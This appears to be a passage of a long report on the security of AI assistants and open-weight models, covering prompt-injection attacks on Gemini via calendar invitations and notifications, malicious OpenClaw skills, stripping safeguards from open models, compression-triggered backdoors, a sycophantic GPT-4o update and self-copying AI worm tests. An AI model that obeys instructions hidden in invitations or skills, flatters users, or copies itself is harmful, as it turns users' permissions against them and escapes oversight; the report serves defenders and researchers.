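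A device can check its model's integrity by computing a hash before loading it and refusing to run a model that has changed. MMGuard, one of the tools Huang and colleagues survey, does this and ties the model to its app, so a stolen copy works poorly elsewhere. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added about half a second to start-up.

If the check is part of an ordinary app, someone who controls the device can remove it. Secure boot makes this harder if its chain of checks includes the software that inspects the model. The check also has to cover more than the weights. The researchers relabelled people as packages by editing the settings, so a hash of Wyze's model alone would not have changed. A check at start-up also doesn't prove which model the device uses an hour later.

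**Hardware that never releases the weights.** A chip could decrypt the weights internally and never send them to ordinary memory. Its power use would still vary with the weights, and someone holding the device could measure that variation. Designers can hide it by splitting each secret value into random parts, but Oesch and colleagues cite designs in which this increased a combined measure of chip area and delay about fivefold. They also describe chips whose encryption researchers broke outright, and cases where a model was locked to a secret key in the hardware but researchers recovered information about the model without reading the key directly.

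Stronger hardware protection is still largely at the planning stage. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked designing and building a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth among the most important projects in AI security. The paper mainly concerns the most advanced AI systems, so such a module may take longer to reach cheap cameras.

Even with a perfect module, an attacker can show the device thousands of pictures, record its outputs and train a substitute model on them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that misleading inputs made with such substitutes worked 67% of the time on average across ten real apps.

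### Replacing a model that someone has copied

A maker that still controls its devices can send them all a new model after a theft. But the thief keeps the old copy and can use it to prepare attacks on the new model. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a model with different settings, it resisted only 30% to 44% of the attacks prepared on the original, depending on how strongly the attacker altered the pictures. And if the maker distributes the new model the way Wyze distributed the old one, the thief can download that too.

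## OpenClaw and Gemini: hostile instructions and add-ons in personal assistants

A sentence in an email can mislead a personal assistant, much as a printed picture can make a camera overlook a person. These assistants use a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so they may read a user's mail, send messages or turn on the heating. Gemini and OpenClaw both have this weakness. Google runs Gemini on its own servers, so it can repair the assistant for everyone at once. OpenClaw is a free program that people run on their own computers, where its developers can't change anything.

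### Why a model can mistake a message for an order

The weakness is prompt injection, in which an AI system obeys instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads.

A language model receives everything as one sequence of text: the provider's instructions, the user's request, and any email or web page the software has fetched. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to follow some parts and only read others, but no separate mechanism enforces this. Models can often distinguish instructions from data, although TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* states that they cannot. Attackers can exploit the cases where models fail to do so.

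Unitree's robots also confused data with commands when they ran part of a Wi-Fi password. Programmers can prevent this by having the software pass the password separately, so that none of its punctuation is treated as part of a command. An assistant can't handle an email this way, because it has to understand the email to be useful. If a user tells it to do what Anna asked in an email, her requests are instructions. Whether to act on a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and both can be hard to tell from the text.

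Providers therefore add filters that look for hostile text. If a filter misses 1% of attacks and an attacker sends 100 differently worded messages, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the misses are independent. Users of a hosted assistant share the same model and filter, so wording that works against one user will probably work against others until the provider changes the model or the filter.

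An attack on an assistant that can only chat may produce a wrong answer. If the assistant can open files and send messages, the attacker can use it to leak the files, and if it can work a door lock, the attacker can use it to let in a burglar. The attacker doesn't need the user's password, because the assistant already has the user's permissions.

### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested hostile instructions on three Google products: Gemini's web app, its phone app and Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts. Each attack began with something a stranger can send, such as an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation, and the attacker needed to know only the victim's email address.

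Gemini divided its work among agents with their own tools, such as a calendar agent and a smart-home agent. A central model called the orchestrator planned each task and chose the agents. In a typical attack, the researchers sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent then passed the title to the orchestrator along with the rest of the schedule. The instructions were for Gemini to wait until the user typed a common word, such as "thanks", and then use the smart-home agent.

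Google had partly anticipated this and did not let agents launch each other. But the calendar agent's answer went to the orchestrator, which could launch any agent. The researchers used this route to open a window, switch on a boiler and turn on lights. On Android phones, they also started a Zoom call that filmed the user and made the browser send the titles of six meetings to a server that logged them.

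The invitation had to appear in the victim's calendar. People can choose to see only invitations from known senders, but the researchers assumed that most never change the default. The stricter setting also doesn't protect against attackers the victim knows, such as a jealous spouse or a former friend.

Nassi and colleagues rated each attack by combining its likelihood with its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. They then estimated how much their proposed defences would lower the risk.

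| Attack | Risk | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Filming the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

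Ten of the 14 attacks rate high or above (71%, though the researchers report 73%). Their paper describes experiments for 11. For the other three, they rely on another researcher's demonstration of disinformation and infer the phishing attack and the worm from attacks that worked. The ratings are high mainly because the attacks were so easy that a computing graduate with a laptop could prepare one in less than a day.

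The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google responded on 26 June. By then it had made Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, improved its detection of suspicious links, and deployed classifiers trained to recognise hostile instructions. It had also rerun the original attacks with many variations. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a live product.

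### Whether Google's fixes held

On 17 August 2025 the security company SafeBreach, where Yair works, reported a way around the fixes. SafeBreach (2026) put the hostile text in messages from apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and Signal, which Gemini's voice assistant can read from a phone's notifications. According to Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack*, the attack exploited a difference between what the user perceived and what Gemini's security check evaluated. The user therefore appeared to have approved an action they did not know about.

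SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that attackers could again have controlled smart-home devices and started Zoom calls. They could also have planted a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this memory belongs to the account, so the false fact follows the victim to every device. A repair made on Google's servers also reaches all of a user's devices.

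Google confirmed on 14 November, 89 days after the report, that better classifiers had stopped the attack. Users did not need to install anything. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* says the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims.

In January 2026 a different company, Miggo, showed that calendar invitations could still be dangerous. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes an invitation that made Gemini summarise the victim's private meetings in a new calendar event that the attacker could read. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research said the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the first study. Google added further protections.

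Nassi and colleagues had predicted that an attacker facing all their proposed defences would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. Google's defences only partly overlapped with that set, so the later attacks don't strictly refute the prediction. They show that Google had closed particular routes without fixing the underlying weakness. Every user got each repair, so f was zero, but Google took three or four months to develop each of the first two.

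### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and receives instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026). It can open files and run commands. Koi (2026), a security company, says people also connect it to their email, calendars and notes, and tell it about their money and health.

Owners add abilities to OpenClaw by installing "skills". *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a skill as an instruction manual, typically one text file, that tells the agent how to use its tools. A skill might explain how to summarise a YouTube video. People share skills through ClawHub, the project's public registry, and an owner can install one by asking the agent in ordinary words. If the agent is unsure which skill the owner means, it searches ClawHub and takes the top result.

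The owner has told the agent to follow a skill's instructions, so a malicious skill doesn't have to trick the model into following them. Many skills also need powerful tools. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 skills visible in June 2026 and found signs of at least one sensitive ability in 85% of them. About 58% mentioned running commands and 57% mentioned using the network. These text matches don't show that a skill is harmful. A weather skill, for example, has to use the network.

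### ClawHavoc: 341 malicious skills out of 2,857

In late January 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from his own OpenClaw agent. He found that 341 (12%) were malicious, and 335 of those seemed to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

The skills had professional-looking documentation and useful-sounding names. They included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own. Each came with instructions to install another program first. On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't inspect. On a Mac it was a command to paste into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, Telegram sessions, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency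 wallet.

So most of the campaign used ordinary malware, delivered in a new way, through skills. Six skills outside the campaign worked differently. Two ran the code they advertised but hid a backdoor about 180 lines down, which opened when someone used the search function. Another posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's stored credentials to an outside address.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above genuine ones. False rankings matter more when an agent may choose the top result for its owner.

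Later counts are higher but hard to compare. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, including some that posed as security scanners. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen to under 8% because the registry had grown even faster. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* counted at least 1,184, which *Towards Secure Agent Skills* traces to 12 accounts, one of them responsible for 677. The counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

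None of them shows how many people were harmed. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing AI skills and later added code to steal credentials, and that one family of copies had 1.7 million downloads. But download counts don't measure how many people were harmed, and ClawHavoc had already shown that attackers can inflate them.

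### ClawHub as a partial central control

OpenClaw's developers have no access to users' computers, but most skills pass through ClawHub, which gives the developers some of the control a maker has through its back end. At first they used little of it. Anyone could upload skills, and an early response to ClawHavoc was to let users report suspicious ones (The Hacker News, 2026).

In February OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. VirusTotal examines every new skill, partly with a language model that summarises what the skill does. ClawHub approves skills that appear benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw admitted in the announcement that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a scanner that looks for known malware won't detect harmful instructions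 written in plain language.

The registry, ClawHub, could act quickly once it knew what to remove, and it took down large numbers of ClawHavoc skills. In June it had to deal with add-ons that outsiders had published under official-looking names, a problem that *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) also covers. According to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news summary in Chinese, the security company Manifold disclosed 23 of these among 1,508 add-ons on 17 June. ClawHub tightened its naming rules the same day and had removed all 23 by 19 June. Nobody had found malicious code in them.

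Finding malicious skills proved harder. Unit 42 examined the registry from February to May, after the new scanning was in place, and found five harmful skills that anyone could still download. Two delivered malware that steals data from Macs, using almost the same trick as ClawHavoc. Another hid its malicious command in a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip large files. Other researchers had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. After Unit 42's report, OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. On 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would also help with scanning. Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, has an interest in such findings because it sells protection against malicious skills, including a product from Koi.

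The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme that made money for its operator. The other presented itself as a financial adviser. Before every answer, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website, and it recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill.

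*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June 2026 test that used the same gap. A security firm published a harmless-looking skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a link. After the skill passed every check, the firm changed the content behind the link. Daily scans of the skill's files wouldn't detect this change, because the files stay the same. Videostrong's TV boxes got past Google's tests in much the same way.

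Xiong and Zhang evaluated three scanners, which disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all assessed (38%). To check the scanners' accuracy, two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and agreed that 69 deserved a closer look by a human. After weighting, the best scanner, which uses a language model, had flagged 61% of such skills. VirusTotal had flagged 25%, and a tool that checks the code for known patterns had flagged 22%. "Deserving a closer look" is a much broader category than "malicious", and the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March. The rates for the whole registry could be quite different, but these results give an owner little reason to treat a clean scan as proof of safety.

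Users' reviews don't make up for this, since 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. Attackers can also avoid the registry. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) notes that researchers found malicious skills on the code-sharing site GitHub as well.

### What each owner has to repair

When ClawHub blocks a skill, it stops new downloads but does not remove the copies people have already installed. Unit 42 found that some ClawHavoc skills posed as automatic updaters and set up a scheduled task that kept the attackers' connection alive even after the owner deleted the skill. An owner has to learn of the problem, delete the skill, look for whatever it left behind, and change every password and key it could have read, whereas Google's users had nothing to remove after the Gemini flaws came to light.

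OpenClaw itself also needs updates, and owners have reasons to put them off. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that a large rewrite of the program broke many existing skills. New software is also occasionally dangerous. In early 2026 an attacker took over the publishing account of the maintainer of Axios, a software package, and released a malicious version. This version affected computers running OpenClaw, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026).

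Some copies are also open to anyone on the internet. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw Security Crisis Deepens* (May 2026), a secondary source, put the number at more than 135,000. This is a rough estimate at best, because ClawSpiral gives the same figure for copies that require no login. Its claim that 820 malicious skills made up about 20% of ClawHub also doesn't fit Koi's total.

A copy becomes reachable when it accepts connections from any network instead of only from the computer it runs on. Home routers normally block such connections, so many of the exposed copies probably run on rented servers. If a copy requires no login, a stranger can give it orders without prompt injection. The developers can choose safer settings for new installations, but the owners have to secure existing ones.

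### The case for running an assistant at home

A self-run assistant can keep its memory, files and chat logs on the owner's computer. No single server holds every OpenClaw user's history, so an intruder can't read all the histories at once, the way one did with the Eiliko robots. If the agent uses a hosted model, however, the model's provider receives the text of each request. Malicious skills also targeted the locally stored information.

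An OpenClaw owner can decide what the assistant may do, for example by connecting one email account and nothing else. With Gemini, Google chooses which actions the assistant must confirm with the user, and it can change or withdraw features. An OpenClaw owner who installs no skills and keeps the program off the public internet avoids ClawHavoc and most connections from strangers. Hostile text in incoming messages would still be a danger, as it is for Gemini.

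People who dislike the project's choices can also build something safer. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* describes two related programs, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, whose users have to install the connection to ClawHub themselves, while OpenClaw enables it by default. ZeroClaw also restricts which commands may use the network. Gemini's users have no alternative version to switch to.

Openness also helps researchers. Koi could audit every skill on ClawHub because anyone could download them, while outsiders can only test how Gemini responds. But the registry's operators can withdraw that access. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible and the text of users' comments disappeared.

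Independence from a vendor is also practical, because an assistant that runs at home keeps working if its developers lose interest. But if it relies on a hosted model, the provider can still raise the price or close the account. Owners can avoid that by running an open-weight model, since nobody can take back their copy.

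## gpt-oss-120b: a model that cannot be recalled

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The model ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company was able to withdraw the update within days. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download. If that model had turned out to be faulty, OpenAI could have published a better one but could not have taken back the copies people already had.

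### Withdrawing a faulty update

The GPT-4o update reached users on 24 and 25 April and made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One likely cause was that OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI's measurements looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it.

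By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything, but some had been getting bad advice for up to five days.

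### What OpenAI can still do about gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b together with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The number in each name is the model's approximate count of weights, in billions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, notes that these were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

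*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. This figure doesn't measure how many people use the model, because one company's servers may download the same files many times and a single download can serve thousands of customers. For comparison, *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open models between November 2023 and March 2026.

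The six powers of central control look very different for the two models.

| Power | GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers | Downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| See use | Early use and feedback revealed the fault | Download counts, and whatever people choose to publish |
| Refuse or limit requests | Filters and account limits | Only the refusals trained into the model, which users can remove |
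| Update | A new system prompt in one night | A new model, which owners may ignore |
| Roll back | About 24 hours for everyone | Only if each owner does it |
| Revoke access | OpenAI can close an account | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Switch off | OpenAI can retire the model | Websites can delete the files, but existing copies keep working |

Licences are weak because a developer has to discover a violation and then sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Deleting files from a website works somewhat better. Bengio and colleagues consider it a significant barrier for casual users, but anyone determined can look for a copy elsewhere.

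Many people use large open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own servers, because the hardware is expensive. The company has all six powers over the copies it runs. It could withdraw a faulty gpt-oss-120b from its customers in a day, much as OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI could only ask the company to do so.

### Counting altered models

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as for help with a weapon. Someone who has the weights can remove these refusals by training the model further or editing it, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building a model. Özcan and colleagues also point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by training it on harmless material, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. A company that trains a model to talk like a cartoon bear could therefore end up with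 a model that refuses less than the original did.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 models with missing safeguards among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or under 2%. The number of new ones appearing each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

In September 2026, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reported 12,360 repositories (pages that hold a model or a dataset) connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held an original altered model, 8,164 held a compressed version of one, 547 held a blend of several models, and 178 held a malicious dataset. The total can't be compared with the earlier one to measure growth, because the two studies searched differently. An AI model sorted the repositories, so some are probably in the wrong group.

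The compressed versions make up two thirds of the total, and they make altered models harder to remove. Compression shrinks a model so that it runs on an ordinary computer. Other people usually compress the model and upload the result under their own names, so the compressed versions may stay online even if Hugging Face deletes the original. The same study found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use or recommend a model without safeguards.

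None of these figures measures harm. Some people probably want such models for fiction or security research, or because they are tired of needless refusals.

### From a laboratory to a talking toy

A model the size of gpt-oss-120b will not fit in a toy, but much smaller ones can. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others on the list.

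A small model may go through several people and companies before it reaches a product. Suppose a laboratory publishes one, and a volunteer trains it further to tell bedtime stories. Someone else compresses it to fit a phone's memory. A supplier in another country loads that version onto a circuit board with a microphone. A toy brand then buys the board, perhaps knowing only that it came with "AI".

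*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) measured how common such alterations are on Hugging Face. Models trained further on worked examples received 21% of downloads, and models given more general training received 16%. About 7% of downloads went to models altered at least twice. For the study, four people examined models by hand, partly to establish whether each derived from another, because the site's records and the developers' descriptions did not contain enough information. Nobody could do this for the whole site, which had about 2 million models according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Download counts also can't show which toys or phones a model went into.

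A flaw in the laboratory's model passes down this chain much more easily than a repair does. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a repair to an open-weight model helps only where the people who built on the model choose to adopt the repair. The story-telling toy has four parties between the laboratory and the owner. If each passes on a repair 80% of the time, independently of the others, the repair reaches 0.8⁴, or 41%, of such products. The share of copies that never gets a fix, f, is then at least 59%, even if every owner installs the repairs they receive.

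Better tools for tracing models would help a brand learn which model it is selling. A developer can hide an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in a model, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after compression or further training. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to judge whether one came from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but covering a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods do not handle models made by merging several others.

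### Malware in a model file

Loading a model file can infect a computer with malware before anyone uses the model. A model file should contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but one widely used format, Pickle, can also contain instructions that the computer runs while opening the file. Pickle was designed to save and rebuild any kind of object in the Python programming language, and rebuilding some objects requires running code. An attacker can hide malware among those instructions and upload the file as a useful model.

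Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face in early 2024 and were still finding some a year later, although protections existed by then. The popular software library Keras had a similar weakness, because its model files could include small custom programs. Newer versions have a safe mode that blocks these programs, but Keras still runs the old, unsafe code when a file is labeled as coming from an older version.

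Safer formats leave out the instructions. The best known, safetensors, stores only the weights and a short description of their layout, so the file contains no code to run. This prevents the Pickle attack, but a model often comes with separate scripts, which may be malicious, and the program that reads the file may have bugs.

A safe format also doesn't show how the model will behave. Smith and Ingram cite research in which an attacker prepares a model that behaves normally until someone compresses it. Compression rounds the weights, and the attacker has chosen them so that the rounded values produce different behaviour. The volunteer in the toy's supply chain could test the full model and find nothing wrong, while every child received the compressed one, so the brand would have to test the version it ships. Smith and Ingram also advise checking a file's digital signature and trying out new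 models on an isolated computer.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI would be unable to withdraw gpt-oss-120b after release, so it first tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own training methods to try to make the model more dangerous.

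OpenAI first trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused requests but kept its general abilities. It then trained the model to perform as well as possible in biology and computer hacking, and compared the results with those of three open-weight models from China and o3, one of its own hosted models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

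The altered gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The altered model was generally the strongest open model, but on most of OpenAI's tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss-120b.

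The hacking results were weaker. The team trained the model on 264 security puzzles, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose too little to rule out chance. In five simulated computer networks, neither the model nor o3 completed any attack without hints. The model's failures had more to do with general clumsiness, such as giving up on promising approaches too soon, than with its knowledge of security.

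OpenAI concluded that releasing the model would add little to existing risks. OpenAI had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also tested more than its competitors did. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, and only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of what happens when someone retrains the model for harmful uses.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models. Retraining would have raised those models' scores, so gpt-oss-120b probably added even less to the existing danger than the comparison indicates. However, the researchers had relatively little training data, used simple tools, and did not try to teach gpt-oss-120b the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might get further.

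The tests also measured only what an attacker could do in August 2025. Anyone who kept a copy can retrain it years later with better methods and data. This may matter little for gpt-oss-120b, because an attacker would more likely start from a newer and stronger open model. But somebody has to judge, before each of those models is released, how it might be misused long afterwards.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

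Another approach is to build models that resist alteration. Early methods trained a finished model to refuse to discuss a dangerous subject or to "unlearn" it. They mostly failed because this kind of training tends to hide knowledge without removing it, so a little more training brings it back. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of such methods often claim they can resist thousands of steps of retraining, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. When other teams tested the methods, the best resisted several hundred.

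*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama with special defences. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and rejected any that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by more than a tenth. They rated how fully the model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. Every model, including the five with special defences, scored above 0.74 for compliance after at least one attack.

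Filtering the training data works better, because the model is never trained on the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Before training, they searched the texts for terms associated with biological threats and discarded documents that contained at least two. In a milder version, they used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The strict filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

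The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That was more than ten times better than the earlier methods, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data and skill could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 in computing. In their own experiment, they left viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict the properties of proteins, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. They then measured how much retraining it took to restore the lost ability. The cost rose with the size of the model, but even the largest, with 3 billion weights, needed only $47 to $79 of computing.

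*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) improved on filtering by working against the unwanted subject throughout training. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with 1.03 billion weights, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, which is encouraging for bigger models. The method harmed performance in biology, the closest neighbouring subject, somewhat more than filtering alone did.

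Twenty times a very small number is still small, however. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight and token, so the number of operations here is

6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶

A single data-centre chip does this in about 40 seconds at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume. Larger models would take longer, but the method would have to improve greatly before the amount of computing required was enough by itself to stop a determined attacker. Finding good training material may be the greater obstacle, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how great.

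Filtering also did not stop O'Brien and colleagues' models from using dangerous information supplied to them, for example by a search tool. Adding an older type of safeguard helped, but no combination the researchers tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing an entire scientific field works fairly well, while removing examples of bad behaviour such as abusive language does not. Hacking is difficult to filter because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. How thoroughly a developer filters may matter too. OpenAI cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half, and the model was no worse at biology than a similar OpenAI model without the cut. Frightening a child takes no rare knowledge, so no filter could keep someone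 from retraining a talking toy's model to do it.

### The dispute over open release

If safeguards can't be made to last, should developers publish weights at all? Supporters argue first that publishing them allows outside scrutiny. Some research into how models work requires the weights, and the tampering studies above would have been impossible without them. Casper and colleagues, who spend most of their paper on the risks, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

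Like OpenClaw's owners, households that run an open-weight model can keep their conversations at home, and the model keeps working whatever happens to its developer. That permanence also makes a recall impossible. ChatGPT's users were presumably glad to lose the sycophantic GPT-4o, but the provider of a hosted model can also withdraw one that people depend on, and a companion robot built around it would stop responding.

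Tse and colleagues note that open models also help defenders, because security teams can run them on their own computers to look for vulnerabilities and respond to attacks without depending on a few providers. When Spur took apart a suspicious TV box, it had to work around Claude's refusals. A capable enough open model without refusals would have avoided that problem. Attackers can use the same models, even inside malware. Tse and colleagues have a stake in open models, since their framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, but they describe the dangers of openness at length.

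Critics answer that a developer who publishes a dangerous model can't correct the mistake and may not learn of it. Nobody can monitor private copies for misuse or warn the victims. Some of the harm is already well documented. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Tse and colleagues also point out that a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one, which favours caution. A developer who is unsure could therefore start with a small group of users and widen access as evidence comes in. Özcan and colleagues propose making this the general rule, with more openness for models that have been shown to be safe. The drawback is that researchers and small companies without access can't use the model in the meantime.

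How much a delay achieves depends on what else people can download. Many developers therefore look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other technology. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss-120b. Its weakness is that small increases add up, as both Bengio and colleagues and OpenAI's own researchers warn. Ten releases can each look acceptable compared with the one before, but if each raises the risk by 5%, together they raise it by 63%.

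Supporters of openness reasonably reply that hosted models are not secure either. Users jailbreak them by finding wording that gets a model to break its rules. Wallace and colleagues assumed that a determined attacker could do this to o3, so they compared gpt-oss-120b in biology with a version of o3 that had no refusals. Thieves might also steal a hosted model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers. A stolen model would be as hard to recall as a published one, and it would probably be more capable.

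The reply weakens the case for hosting, but hosting still has an advantage. When someone jailbreaks a hosted model, the provider can notice, close the account and change the filters for everyone, as Google did several times with Gemini. No one can do any of this once someone has stripped the safeguards from an open model and shared the result. Theft of a hosted model's weights would remove the advantage, but a well-guarded model may never be stolen, whereas publishing the weights makes them available to everyone.

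The difference matters most for the strongest models, and open models are catching up with those. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 research agenda with more than 100 contributors, estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It describes filtered training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. But it says prevention alone can't be relied on once weights are public, and it calls for societies to prepare for misuse, for example by patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. On that view, keeping a dangerous ability out of open models for a year is worthwhile if defenders use the time to prepare.

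By contrast, a small model that tells stories inside a toy gives criminals little they cannot already get, and it can keep a child's conversations within the home. Its main drawback is that fixes for its flaws may never reach the toy.

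## Laboratory AI worms: malware that runs its own model

Anyone can build an open-weight model into malware, and the model's developer can't take that copy back. In 2026 two groups tested whether such a model could direct a worm. A team led from the University of Toronto built one that spread through an isolated network of 33 machines. Anthropic ran models on cheap hardware, including Android TV boxes, and concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves between household devices.

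A year earlier, in 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks that a self-copying model would have to master, such as obtaining computing power, copying weights and keeping a copy running. The models succeeded at many of these tasks and were improving rapidly, but the researchers did not yet consider them a credible threat.

### A worm that plans each attack

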